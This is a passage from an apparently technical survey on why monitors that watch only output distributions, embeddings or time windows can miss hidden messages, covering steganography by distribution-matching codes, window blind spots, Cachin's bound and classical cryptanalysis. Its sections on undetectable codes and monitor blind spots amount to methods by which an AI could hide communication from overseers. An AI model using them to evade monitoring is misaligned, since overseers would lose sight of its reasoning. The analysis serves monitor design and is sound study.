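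Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) compared several such tests in *ASK-NN*, using samples of 250 Gaussian vectors in 2 to 2,500 dimensions. When only the means differed, MMD and a classical test for means detected the difference most often. When the means agreed but the spread differed, ASK-NN did best, followed by MMD. ASK-NN counts how often a reference vector's nearest neighbor is another reference vector. An older nearest-neighbor test lost almost all its power, although a theorem guarantees that it detects any difference given enough data. A monitor with such a guarantee may therefore still miss differences at the sample sizes an operator has.

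Like a histogram, MMD is also blind to a swap of two equally common messages and to the order of messages within a window.

### What the encoder discards

All of these calculations start after encoding, so they cannot separate two wordings with the same vector. Such wordings share a cell in Mahran's sense. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on what embeddings fail to capture, developers train most encoders on data for retrieval, entailment or paraphrase. An encoder that placed paraphrases together perfectly would give "the train is late" and "the train is delayed" the same vector. If a sender hid a bit in the choice between them, the vector would not change, and every monitor built on the encoder would fail to detect the bit, whatever the traffic.

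Current encoders are far from this ideal. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested a small encoder on 8,327 texts, each with a faithful rewrite and a near-copy containing one wrong fact, such as "beryllium" for "magnesium". The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.827 for the faithful rewrite and 0.992 for the near-copy. The near-copy was closer to the original in 99.6% of cases. An embedding monitor of this sort may react strongly to open rewording and hardly at all to a codebook that swaps one noun for another.

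The rewrites in that test were about five times as long as the originals, which explains part of the gap. In *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025), manually checked paraphrases typically had a similarity above 0.9 to the original, but similarity fell when the lengths were very different. Smaller edits move the vector less. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gives a similarity of 0.96 between the two versions. Negating one of the two sentences raises it to 0.98. *LexiMark* (2025), which marks training data by substituting synonyms, reached 99.49% similarity with one encoder. This is a favorable case because the method accepted only synonyms above a strict similarity threshold.

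Adeola then trained the encoder to ignore style. The similarity of faithful rewrites rose to 0.982, while that of near-copies with a wrong fact fell to 0.950. Some of the rise reflects a change of scale, because the similarity of contradictory sentence pairs in another dataset also rose, from 0.30 to 0.80. The faithful rewrites now scored higher on average, reversing the earlier order, but the near-copy still ranked closer to the original in about 71% of individual cases. Such training helps a monitor recognize known content, but it removes evidence of messages hidden in the wording.

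Two vectors with a similarity near 1 can still differ. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) recovered the exact wording of 24.5% of short instructions from vectors produced by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. The vectors therefore often retain the writer's choice of wording, though a monitor may not use that information.

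Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a production system's drift guard, which was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewrite changed the meaning of an instruction. The guard raised an alarm only if the cosine similarity between the original and the rewrite fell below 0.60. All 56 edits that changed the meaning scored at least 0.83, so the guard flagged none of them, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. It also flagged none of 15 faithful rewrites, so its detection rate and false-positive rate were both zero.

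A better threshold would not have fixed this guard, because its encoder separated changed from unchanged instructions about as well as chance when Frias compared pairs with equal word overlap. The two strongest of the nine encoder configurations did better at telling reversals from paraphrases, with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random reversal and a random paraphrase in the right order, so 0.5 is chance. These figures come from only ten pairs for each combination of meaning and overlap.

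Embedding drift also matches human judgments of meaning poorly. For *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) had people rate how well each rewritten text kept its original meaning. For most kinds of rewriting, the correlation between rating and drift was only about −0.20, and the embeddings of texts that raters considered faithful often moved substantially. Their earlier benchmark, *PTEB* (2025), reported that paraphrasing the test sentences lowered five encoders' scores on similarity tasks by 3.9 points on average. A drift alarm with a threshold low enough to catch small substitutions will therefore flag many harmless rewordings.

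An encoder trained on style could complement a semantic encoder. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for style encoders, describes one that learns from pairs of texts by the same author on different topics, which encourages it to ignore content. By Mahran's join criterion, adding a style encoder is worthwhile if it separates wordings that the semantic encoder merges. But no encoder helps if the sender chooses synonyms with the same frequencies as everyone else and the monitor uses only the distribution of vectors.

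### Drifts that escape the windows

Even with a perfect encoder and a characteristic kernel, drift detection still depends on the choice of windows. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues observe in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023) that essentially all drift detectors compare time windows. They explain that a universal detector, one that works for every change of a given kind if it has enough data, exists for changes in the data but not for changes in the rule that links the data to their labels. Even where a universal detector exists, some pairs of windows are inadequate.

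Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer give an exact condition for when a windowed detector misses drift. They consider an idealized detector with enough data that sampling noise vanishes. Let D_t be the distribution of signals at time t. For each pair of windows W₁ and W₂, the detector averages D_t over each window and measures the distance between the two averages. It raises an alarm if any distance is above zero.

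Their theorem says that the detector misses a drift exactly when the following holds for every event S and every pair of windows it compares:

average of D_t(S) over W₁ = average of D_t(S) over W₂.

The proof uses only the fact that a metric is zero exactly when two distributions are identical, meaning that they give every event the same probability. Any two metrics, such as total variation distance and MMD with a Gaussian kernel, therefore miss the same drifts if they use the same windows.

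Suppose a radio station sends weather reports by day and news by night. A detector compares the last 24 hours with the next 24 hours, then moves both windows forward. Wherever the boundary falls, each window contains one day's worth of weather and one night's worth of news, so the distance between the windows is always zero even though the distribution changes completely twice a day.

Hinder and colleagues work out which drifts escape three common schemes when the detector updates continuously:

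- Two adjacent sliding windows of length l miss every drift that repeats with period l.
- A fixed reference compared with a sliding window of length l misses a drift that repeats with period l after the reference ends, provided that its average equals the average in the reference.
- A growing reference, which always starts at the beginning of the stream, allows anything to happen during its initial period. After that, the distribution must stay constant at the average of that period.

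If the detector updates only after each chunk of data, any drift confined to a chunk can also escape.

These drifts go undetected because of which times are compared, not because symbols have been relabeled. The radio station's messages keep their meanings, and the same metric would detect the difference if it compared noon with midnight. If a sender adopts a code after the initial reference and keeps it, and the code changes the distribution, the drift is a single step. The theorem implies that all three schemes detect this step in the idealized setting, because it is neither periodic nor constant.

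### The synthetic test and the water leak

Hinder and colleagues tested the predictions on finite data, using streams of 1,000 samples with changes that tests using particular windows should fail to detect. The sliding window held 100 samples, and the initial reference held 100 or 150. They used a permutation MMD test with 2,500 shuffles and recorded the smallest p-value in each stream. All the streams contained drift, so the correct p-value was zero. The table gives the 10% and 90% quantiles of the smallest p-value over 500 runs, or a single 0.00 where both round to that value.

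| Stream | Fixed reference, 100 | Fixed reference, 150 | Growing reference, 100 | Growing reference, 150 | Two sliding windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 0.28–0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Random for 100 samples, then constant | 0.31–0.59 | 0.31–0.54 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.00 |
| Random for 150 samples, then constant | 0.00 | 0.25–0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24–0.45 | 0.00 |
| Random for 100 samples, then periodic | 0.26–0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
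| Random for 150 samples, then periodic | 0.00 | 0.22–0.65 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00 |

Hinder and colleagues report that the results agree with the theorem in all but one case. The periodic stream goes undetected with a fixed reference of 100 samples, which covers one whole cycle, but is detected with a reference of 150, which covers a cycle and a half and so has a different average.

The missed streams have surprisingly high p-values. Even without drift, the smallest of many p-values is usually low, because there are many chances for a low one. Values above 0.2 suggest that the windows in these streams agreed more closely than they would by chance. A second alarm for unusually close agreement might therefore catch some of them. Mahran's definition allows this kind of reversal of a detector's verdicts. Hinder and colleagues caution that such drifts might be numerically unstable.

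The main proposed remedy is to combine detectors with different windows, because the combination misses a drift only if every detector in it does. Sliding windows miss periodic drifts, and a growing reference misses drifts that end in a constant distribution. To escape both, a drift would have to be periodic and eventually constant. A distribution with both properties is constant throughout, so it has no drift. The table supports this, since in every row the two sliding windows or the growing reference of 100 samples gives 0.00.

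Some combinations still fail. For example, sliding windows of 24 hours and 7 hours both miss a pattern that repeats every hour. Each added detector also adds false alarms, so the operator may have to raise the thresholds. Another option is a detector that looks for any change inside a single window instead of comparing the averages of two. Hinder and colleagues state that such detectors do not have these blind spots.

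A detector's blindness to periodic changes can be useful. Hinder and colleagues looked for a leak in a water network by monitoring pressure, which also follows daily and weekly cycles of demand. With one-day windows, their detector flagged weekends. With one-week windows, it mainly flagged the leak, because every window contained the same mix of working days and weekends. They also tested windows of six and a half days to show that the difference did not come from an unstable algorithm. An engineer who wants to ignore an expected cycle can choose a window of the same length, but the detector will then miss any unwanted change with that period.

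### Benchmarks on language-model inputs and outputs

Zakharov and colleagues also tested their distances on hallucinations, claims in a model's response that its source material doesn't support. They treated the model's internal vectors for the prompt and the response as two samples and scored the response by the distance between them. Across two models and three datasets, the AUC was 0.51 to 0.72 for the test of means, 0.53 to 0.73 for MMD and 0.54 to 0.78 for ASK-NN. The distances that capture more than the mean usually did better, but all three still led to many errors.

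Leong's benchmark covers changes in inputs. It applies a sliding-window KS test to the scores of four safety classifiers, which rate how harmful a prompt is. Each stream has 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a changed source, such as paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in mixed languages or known jailbreaks. Four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window lengths and 20 random seeds give 800 runs.

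Every changed stream eventually triggered an alarm. Leong counts a run as a success only if the alarm came after the change and a matching unchanged stream triggered no alarm. By this measure, 86.8% of runs succeeded. False-positive rates on unchanged streams ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. With windows of 100 prompts, the average detection delay was about 40 prompts. Detecting paraphrased prompts took 28 to 35 prompts with the two smaller classifiers and 70 to 86 with the two larger ones.

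These numbers don't show that the monitor detects paraphrase, because the reference prompts were harmless and the paraphrased ones harmful, so the scores would have changed even without rewording. Between 14% and 20% of the paraphrases Leong reviewed were refusals by the model asked to write them. A test of relabeling would compare prompts with their own paraphrases.

In a smaller test, Leong also ran MMD on the classifiers' embeddings. It detected all 120 changed streams at the first full window after the change, with false-positive rates from 0% to 10% over 30 unchanged windows per classifier. This test has the same mismatch between harmless and harmful prompts. Since MMD also uses the whole vector, it can detect changes that leave the distribution of scores unchanged.

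Ordinary variety in the traffic also increased false positives. When Leong calibrated the KS monitor on one kind of harmless prompt and then ran it on a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, its false-positive rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

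## Limits on any monitor that sees only the output distribution

A better statistic sometimes lets a monitor detect a relabeling it would otherwise miss. For example, bigram counts can reveal a swap that single-letter counts miss. But Cachin's model of the warden's task gives a limit that applies to all statistics.

### Cachin's bound

In this model, innocent messages come from a distribution C and messages with hidden content from a distribution S. Willie, who has to tell the two apart, may know both distributions exactly and have unlimited computing power. His test can be a histogram, a neural network or his own judgment as a reader, as long as it depends only on the message.

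Let α be the test's false-positive rate and β its miss rate, which is one minus the detection rate. The test reduces each message to one of two verdicts. Processing two distributions in the same way never increases the relative entropy between them, so the relative entropy between the verdicts is at most that between the messages:

α · log₂( α / (1 − β) ) + (1 − α) · log₂( (1 − α) / β ) ≤ D(C‖S).

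If the test never raises a false alarm, the first term is zero and the second is log₂(1/β), so the miss rate β is at least 2^(−D).

Suppose D is 0.01 bits per output. A test that never raises a false alarm must miss at least 2^(−0.01), or about 99.3%, of single outputs. Tolerating some false alarms helps very little. The detection rate can be at most 2.7% with a false-positive rate of 1%, and at most about 8% with a false-positive rate of 5%.

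Relative entropy adds across independent outputs. At 0.01 bits per output, the total after 100 outputs is 1 bit, and a test with no false alarms must miss at least half of the senders. After 1,000 outputs, the total is 10 bits and the minimum miss rate falls to 2^(−10), about 0.1%.

A 0.1% floor on the miss rate doesn't guarantee that any test reaches it, but for some senders a test does. Suppose 0.69% of a sender's outputs are a symbol that never appears in innocent traffic, and the rest match innocent traffic perfectly. A test that flags this symbol has no false alarms. It misses 2^(−0.01) of single outputs and 2^(−10), or about 0.1%, of runs of 1,000 outputs.

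Cachin calls a system perfectly secure when D is zero. No monitor that sees only the output can then detect hidden communication, even if it analyzes the messages' meaning.

### Several signals for one meaning

A one-to-one relabeling leaves a histogram unchanged only if it swaps equally common symbols. A sender has more freedom with a code that provides several signals for one meaning, as homophonic ciphers have done for centuries. For the earlier source that emits A, B, C and D with frequencies 0.4, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1, a cipher with twenty numbers can assign eight to A, five each to B and C, and two to D. If the sender picks at random among a letter's numbers, each number occurs 5% of the time, and the receiver can still look up which letter it stands for.

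The flat histogram hides how common each letter is, but the sequence of numbers may still show patterns in the order of the letters. If the source emits D only after B, then D's two numbers appear only after one of B's five. The flat histogram is also suspicious in itself wherever normal traffic isn't flat.

To match an uneven reference distribution, the sender can work in the other direction. Encryption first turns the message into random bits, with 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose innocent traffic looks like the four-letter source, with independent letters. The sender then uses this code:

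| Message bit | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Resulting frequency | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The receiver reads A or D as 0 and B or C as 1, then decrypts. Each letter appears exactly as often as in innocent traffic, so the relative entropy between the two distributions is zero.

This code is an example of a coupling, a joint distribution of two variables (here the message bit and the letter) that leaves each one's distribution unchanged. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) proves that an encoding is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. This is because both require the chance of sending a given letter, averaged over all messages, to equal that letter's innocent frequency.

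Some couplings waste capacity. If the sender ignores the message and draws letters from the source, the output is perfectly secure but the receiver learns nothing. The sender could also use A or B for 0 and B, C or D for 1, with probabilities that make each letter appear as often as it does in the source. The receiver then couldn't be sure whether a B meant 0 or 1. If 40% of the Bs stand for 0, a letter conveys only 0.76 bits on average instead of 1.

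The amount that a letter L reveals about the message M is their mutual information,

I(M; L) = H(M) + H(L) − H(M, L),

where H is entropy. Encryption fixes the first term and perfect security fixes the second. The sender therefore communicates most by making the joint entropy H(M, L) as small as possible, which is the second theorem of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues. The joint entropy is 1.86 bits for the code in the table, 2.10 for the ambiguous one and 2.86 for the one that ignores the message.

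*Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025) notes that finding a minimum entropy coupling exactly is strongly NP-hard, so a fast exact method for large alphabets is unlikely. But fast approximations come within one bit of the minimum and preserve both distributions exactly, so they reduce the sender's capacity somewhat without reducing secrecy. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues applied one to text, audio and image models, the measured divergence was no larger than the computer's rounding error. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) argues that the method is too slow for a language model's full vocabulary and sometimes decodes bits incorrectly.

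### How long the message can be

The mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the output, so a perfectly secure message in the four-letter traffic can carry at most 1.86 bits per letter. The code in the table carries a little over half of that.

Codes for longer blocks come closer to the limit, and some don't require the sender to know the letter frequencies. If letters are independent, AB and BA are equally likely whatever the frequencies of A and B. A sender can wait for the source to produce a pair of different letters, then put them in alphabetical order for 0 and in reverse order for 1. About 70% of pairs consist of different letters, which gives 0.35 bits per letter. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) generalizes this to any set of equally likely texts and proves that the payload approaches the entropy of the source as blocks get longer. It also covers sources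 with limited memory, but the sender must then choose the sets more carefully, because changing BD to DB may put a D where the source would never produce one.

Some outputs contain little entropy. The audio model that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested averages 0.35 bits of entropy per sample. At 24,000 samples a second, a perfectly hidden message can contain at most about 8,400 bits, or 1 kilobyte, per second of speech. Their paper mentions hiding 225 kilobytes in a 30-second voicemail, about seven times this limit. The figure would fit within the limit if the unit were kilobits.

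A hidden message replaces randomness that the output would have had anyway, so it need not make the output more complex. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, presents a theorem that contradicts this. According to the theorem, the Kolmogorov complexity of the output (the length of the shortest program that produces it) is at least that of the original text plus that of the hidden message, apart from a small correction.

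Shportko's proof has a gap. It defines two texts as having the same meaning if some description S lets a short program reconstruct either one. It then assumes that a short program can also recover S from one of the texts, which doesn't follow. Any two texts meet the definition, because S can contain both. A sender who discards the original text and transmits only the hidden message would satisfy every condition, and the output would be only as complex as that message. Shportko's experiment shows that one scheme, which hides colors in word choice, raises a perplexity-based score on average, but it gives no reason to expect the same of a code that matches the reference distribution.

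### The square-root law

A sender who hides a message by altering real photographs or recordings (the cover) can rarely match their original statistics exactly. In 1996 Ross Anderson suspected that the safe rate of hiding might then fall toward zero as the amount of cover grows. More cover gives the warden better estimates of its statistics. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) dates the more precise conjecture, a square-root relationship, to 2005 and its first proof to 2006.

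Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, derives the simplest case. The cover consists of n independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability p. The sender overwrites a fraction b of them with message bits, which are 1 with a different probability q. For small b, the relative entropy is approximately

D ≈ n · b² · (p − q)² / ( 2 · p · (1 − p) · ln 2 ) bits.

The fraction appears squared because relative entropy has its minimum, zero, when the distributions match, and near that minimum it grows with the square of a small deviation. To keep D constant as n grows, the sender must reduce b in proportion to 1/√n, so the number of message bits, b · n, grows only as √n.

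Suppose ones make up 60% of the cover and half of the encrypted message, and the sender accepts a total of 1 bit of relative entropy. A cover of 10,000 bits can then hold about 580 message bits. A cover of a million bits, which is 100 times as long, can hold about 5,800, only 10 times as many.

A warden can test for a hidden message by counting the ones. A million bits with no message contain 600,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 490. Hiding 5,800 message bits lowers the expected count by 580, which is hard to tell from chance. Using 5.8% of the cover, as in the smaller case, would lower it by about 5,800, nearly twelve standard deviations. Filler proves that this count eventually achieves error rates as low as the warden likes if the message grows faster than √n. If it grows more slowly, every test eventually becomes useless.

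Sending information in the choice of which bits to change, as well as in their new values, raises the limit to the order of √n · log n, which is still a vanishing share of the cover as n grows. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) extends the law to covers in which each element depends on the one before. Experiments with JPEG images agree with the law. For one hiding method, Filler reports that the payload at a fixed detector error grew as the image size to the power 0.53 or 0.54, depending on the error.

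The square-root law assumes that each change to the cover leaves a mismatch that the sender can't correct elsewhere. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking the law "with a pinch of salt" because other models of hiding allow payloads that grow in proportion to the cover. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) attributes the linear payloads in steganography to the sender's ability to write to the cover, whereas a radio transmitter can only add its signal to noise it doesn't control. A sender that generates text with a language model writes the whole cover, so the law does not apply if the warden's reference is that same model.

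Work from 2026 gives an exact constant for one radio setting. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, consider a weak covert signal on top of a public broadcast. Willie knows the protocol, timing and channel, and subtracts his best estimate of the broadcast. Noise with variance σ₀² remains, partly from his receiver and partly from errors in the subtraction. If Bob, the receiver, has noise of variance σ_B², the largest covert payload over n uses of the channel is approximately

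(σ₀² / σ_B²) · √(δ · n) / ln 2 bits,

where δ is the allowed relative entropy in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). With equal noise on both sides and δ = 0.01, a million uses carry about 144 bits. If half of Willie's noise came from subtraction errors, eliminating those errors would halve the payload. Better information about the broadcast therefore helps the warden by a constant factor, but the payload still grows as √n.

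Willie has to know how strong the remaining noise is. If it varies unpredictably from day to day, a little extra power from a covert signal looks to him like a noisy day. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) surveys settings in which this uncertainty lets the covert payload grow linearly, and also covers senders who know the channel's state and can adapt their signals to it.

### Who knows the reference distribution

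A perfect match is possible only if the sender knows the distribution of innocent covers, as *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) emphasizes, or at least enough of its structure to find equally likely alternatives. Suppose the sender uses the code that produces A, B, C and D with frequencies of 0.4, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1, but in innocent traffic the frequency of A is 0.35 and that of D is 0.15. The relative entropy is 0.02 bits per letter. In 1,000 letters the sender produces about 100 Ds, where innocent traffic would have about 150. That gap is more than four standard deviations, so a monitor that knows the true frequencies will easily detect the code.

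Ker doubts that anyone can know the exact distribution of photographs. A generative model gives the sender exact output probabilities, but a code that matches them perfectly helps only if the monitor also expects output from that model. If the innocent messages on a channel come from people, a detector of machine-written text may flag the sender's messages without finding anything hidden in them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that generative models still have difficulty approximating complex distributions, and that normal content shifts over time.

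The monitor also needs a reference, and a trustworthy one may be impossible to collect for a model's reasoning. Cachin's bound still holds when the reference is poor, because it already covers a monitor that has a perfect one. A monitor with a poor reference does worse than the bound permits. It may miss a code that a better reference would reveal, or flag innocent messages because they differ from an outdated reference.

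### Keys and computing power

The code in the table matches the reference only if the message bits are random, so the sender encrypts the message first. In the usual eight-bit text encoding, every English letter begins with a 0, so an unencrypted English message would make every eighth symbol an A or a D. Traffic with no hidden message would show this pattern for twenty characters in a row only about once in a million times.

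*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* gives codes that need no shared secret, but it assumes that the message already looks random. By contrast, *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, which studies senders who may alter a given cover only slightly, relies on a carefully designed key to keep the altered covers in the right distribution.

Perfectly random bits require a one-time pad, with a key as long as the message. Most practical senders instead expand a short key, perhaps 128 bits, into a long stream that only looks random. There are at most 2^128 such streams, a tiny fraction of the possible million-bit strings. The output distribution is therefore far from a perfect match, and Cachin's bound no longer protects the sender. A warden with unlimited computing power could try every key until a sensible message appeared.

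No real monitor can try 2^128 keys, so in 2002 Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proposed a weaker standard called computational security. It requires only that no test running in a feasible amount of time (formally, polynomial in the length of the key) can distinguish hidden messages from innocent ones noticeably better than chance. A monitor facing such a system is not strictly blind, since a working test exists, but it is blind in practice because nobody can run that test.

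This approach also relaxes the need to know the reference distribution. *Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems* calls it distribution-free because the sender needs samples of innocent covers but no formula for their probabilities. The basic method is rejection sampling. A function that depends on the secret key assigns random-looking bits to every cover, and the sender keeps drawing innocent covers until the bits assigned to one match the message. Hiding one bit takes two draws on average, ten bits about 1,000, and twenty bits about a million. Ker observes that this takes a lot of work and gives a very small payload per cover.

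Short keys cause a further problem when the sender changes only some parts of an existing cover, because the key also determines where the message is. If there are few enough keys, the warden can check the locations each one would select and look for a set with unusual statistics. Ker proves that the square-root law holds only if the key grows at least in proportion to the payload. With a much shorter key, an arbitrarily accurate detector exists even for payloads that the law would otherwise allow, though it may need to search very many keys.

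### Covers with little randomness

If innocent traffic always consists of the same symbol, any other symbol gives the sender away. Similarly, if a language model always emits its most probable next token (a word or part of a word), the prompt determines the whole output, so a monitor with the original model can rerun the prompt and compare the results.

To hide a message in such output, someone would have to alter the model so that a different token becomes the most probable. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) proves a minimum for how much this must change the model's token probabilities. In its example, each token carries 10 hidden bits, and the original model gives its first choice a probability of 0.5 and the token the message requires 0.3. Making the second token the most probable requires a change of at least about 0.038 bits of relative entropy per token on average. This minimum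 would be higher if the model were more confident in its first choice. An auditor who can read the model's probabilities could measure the change directly, without waiting for enough text to accumulate.

### A monitor with another source of information

Perfect security protects the sender only against a monitor that sees nothing but the messages. Suppose A, B, C and D are a weather station's reports of sun, cloud, rain and snow. A sender who uses the code in the table produces each report as often as an honest station would, but the reports are unrelated to the weather. Only 29.5% of them are correct, which is the collision probability of the source, and a warden who can also see the weather can detect this. If honest reports are always right, flagging any wrong report gives no false alarms, and the chance of missing the sender over ten independent reports is about five in a million.

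Cachin's bound still holds here, but now applies to pairs of weather and report. The relative entropy for these pairs is 1.86 bits, so a test without false alarms could miss as few as 27.5% of single reports. The weather fully determines an honest report, so a sender has no randomness in which to hide a message.

The extra information can also come from the receiver's behavior, which Anwar and colleagues use to look for hidden messages that cannot be detected from the text alone. Mahran proves a related limit for a model that controls one channel, such as its written reasoning. If the evaluator checks the channels against one another, as the warden does when he compares each report with that day's weather, the model can hide the difference between two cases only when the channels outside its influence also fail to distinguish them.

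## What a relabeled message still reveals

A one-to-one relabeling changes the symbols' names but keeps every relation between them, such as which are common and which tend to follow which. An analyst who knows the underlying language can often recover the codebook and read the message by matching these relations to those of the language.

### The index of coincidence

Collision probability, the chance that two random draws match, is blind to every one-to-one relabeling, including simple substitution, the cipher that swaps each letter for exactly one other. Cryptanalysts have found this useful for a century. William Friedman, an American cryptanalyst, introduced the statistic in 1922 under the name index of coincidence. For a text of N letters in which the i-th letter of the alphabet occurs nᵢ times, it is

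IC = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / ( N(N − 1) ).

Friedman's *The Index of Coincidence and Its Applications in Cryptanalysis* (1987 reprint) gives a match rate of 0.066 for pairs of English letters enciphered with the same alphabet, and 0.038, or about 1/26, for chance matches. A text of 100 letters contains 4,950 pairs. About 327 of them should match if the text is English and about 190 if the letters are random, with a standard deviation of about 14 in the random case. Even a short text can therefore be enough to tell whether its letter frequencies are as uneven as those of ordinary language.

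Relabeling letters one-to-one doesn't change the index of coincidence, so the index is useful alongside a histogram. If the letter frequencies look nothing like English but the index is close to 0.066, the text may well be English with its letters relabeled. This isn't proof, because other languages have similar values and a random source can have the same uneven frequencies.

Friedman also used the index on a cipher that changes its alphabet with every letter, in a cycle of up to 125 alphabets. Letters one cycle apart share an alphabet, and they fall in the same column when the text is written in rows one cycle long. Friedman tried six row lengths on a message of 539 letters and counted the pairs of identical letters within columns. Rows of 115 letters gave 60 such pairs out of a possible 1,006, a rate of 0.060. The other lengths gave rates of 0.033 to 0.044, so the cycle had to be 115 letters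 long.

The other messages began at different points in the cycle, and Friedman lined them up by counting matches in the same way. This left 115 ordinary substitutions, each with text from all 26 messages, and he had not yet guessed what any letter meant.

### How much text determines the codebook

Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) gives a formula for how much text an analyst needs to identify the codebook. The 26 letters can be rearranged in 26! ways. If all are equally likely, the entropy of the key is H(K) = log₂ 26!, or about 88.4 bits.

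There are 2^(4.7N) strings of N letters, since log₂ 26 is about 4.7. Only about 2^(RN) of them are plausible English, where R is the entropy of English per letter. The difference, D = 4.7 − R, is the redundancy per letter. Decoding a message with a wrong codebook gives a more or less random string, which is plausible English with a probability of about 2^(−DN). The expected number of wrong codebooks that give plausible text is therefore about

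2^(H(K)) · 2^(−DN) = 2^(H(K) − DN).

The expected number of wrong codebooks that fit the message falls to 1 when N reaches H(K)/D, which Shannon calls the unicity distance. With 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, this distance is 88.4/3.2, or about 28 letters. The transition is sharp. At 20 letters the formula gives about 20 million wrong codebooks, although many of these differ only in letters that the message doesn't contain. At 40 letters, the chance that any wrong codebook fits is about one in 800 billion.

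The unicity distance depends on the estimate of R. *Information Theory* (2005), a set of course notes, cites an experimental value of 1.2 bits when many preceding letters are known, but uses 2 bits for long messages. These values give distances of about 25 and 33 letters, respectively.

Shannon reports that a message of 30 letters nearly always has a unique solution, while it is usually easy to find several for a message of 20 letters. The figure of 30 in his summary comes partly from a mistake: he gives log₁₀ 26! as about 20, which a preface on the website of the IACR, an association of cryptologists, corrects to about 27. With his redundancy estimate of 0.7 decimal digits per letter, the corrected value would give 38 letters. His more careful calculation still gives about 27 letters, because it allows for short messages not using the whole alphabet, and so not the whole key.

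In principle, an analyst who doesn't know the language needs only a little more text. If the text could be in any of 1,000 equally likely languages with similar redundancy, the analyst has to determine about 10 more bits, which takes about three more letters.

By the same reasoning, Shannon considers a claimed solution trustworthy if it works for a text considerably longer than the unicity distance, and highly suspicious if the text is no longer than that. An analyst who searches many short messages for secret codes will find convincing solutions even where there is no code.

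### A codebook of 10,000 words

Suppose the sender rearranges a vocabulary of 10,000 words instead of 26 letters. The key is now log₂(10,000!) bits, or about 118,000. If an average word has five letters, it carries 6 to 10 bits at the 1.2 to 2 bits per letter given in *Information Theory*. A word chosen at random from 10,000 would carry 13.3 bits, so the redundancy is between 3.3 and 7.3 bits per word. The unicity distance is then roughly 16,000 to 36,000 words, the length of a long report or a short book.

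This estimate treats the codebook as a single unit, but an analyst would learn common words much sooner than rare ones. If a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as it roughly is in natural language, the most common of the 10,000 words should occur about 2,000 times in a text of 20,000 words. The rarest has less than a one-in-five chance of occurring. The analyst could therefore read most of the text while knowing nothing about much of the codebook.

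### Possible in principle and feasible

Past the unicity distance, only one codebook fits, but the analyst still has to find it. Shannon imagined a machine that tries one key every microsecond, which would take trillions of years even for a 26-letter alphabet. People can solve such ciphers in newspapers because they test part of a key at a time. They can check a guess about one letter against its frequency, its neighbors and how often it appears doubled, and ruling out a wrong guess eliminates every key that contains it.

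In a message of 200 letters, Shannon expects few letters to fall outside their usual frequency group. Sorting the letters into four groups by frequency cuts the number of possible keys by a factor of about a trillion. Even without this sorting, an analyst who could always split the remaining keys into two equally likely halves would need only about 88 tests to find the right one among all 26! keys.

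This works only if a partly correct key makes the text look partly right. Shannon considers an imaginary language whose meaningful messages are a random selection from all strings of 1,000 letters. Partial solutions would then give almost no clues, so solving even a simple substitution would require trying nearly every key. Yet this language could have the same redundancy as English, and therefore the same unicity distance. The unicity distance therefore measures how much evidence there is, but not how much work it takes to use it.

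### Frequency attacks on encrypted databases

Some encrypted databases use deterministic encryption, which always turns the same value into the same ciphertext so that a server can search for equal values without decrypting them. To someone without the key, this amounts to a one-to-one relabeling of the values in a column, however strong the cipher is.

Naveed, Kamara and Wright (2015), in *Inference Attacks on Property-Preserving Encrypted Databases*, tested how much an outsider could recover from the records of the 200 largest hospitals in a 2009 US dataset. As a reference they used a 2004 edition of the dataset, which had fewer than 4% of its hospitals in common. The simplest attack, frequency analysis, matches the most common ciphertext to the most common value in the reference, the second most common to the second, and so on. If the reference frequencies are right and the records are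 independent, this matching gives the most likely codebook. *An Efficiently Searchable Encrypted Data Structure for Range Queries* (2017) likewise cites a result by Lacharité and Paterson that frequency analysis is expected to be the optimal attack.

The table shows results for a variant that finds the permutation with the smallest distance between the two histograms. Naveed and colleagues found that this variant decrypted exactly the same ciphertexts as matching by rank.

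| Attribute | Possible values | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 2 | All patients in every hospital |
| Mortality risk | 4 | All patients in 99% of hospitals |
| Disease severity | 4 | All patients in 51% of hospitals |
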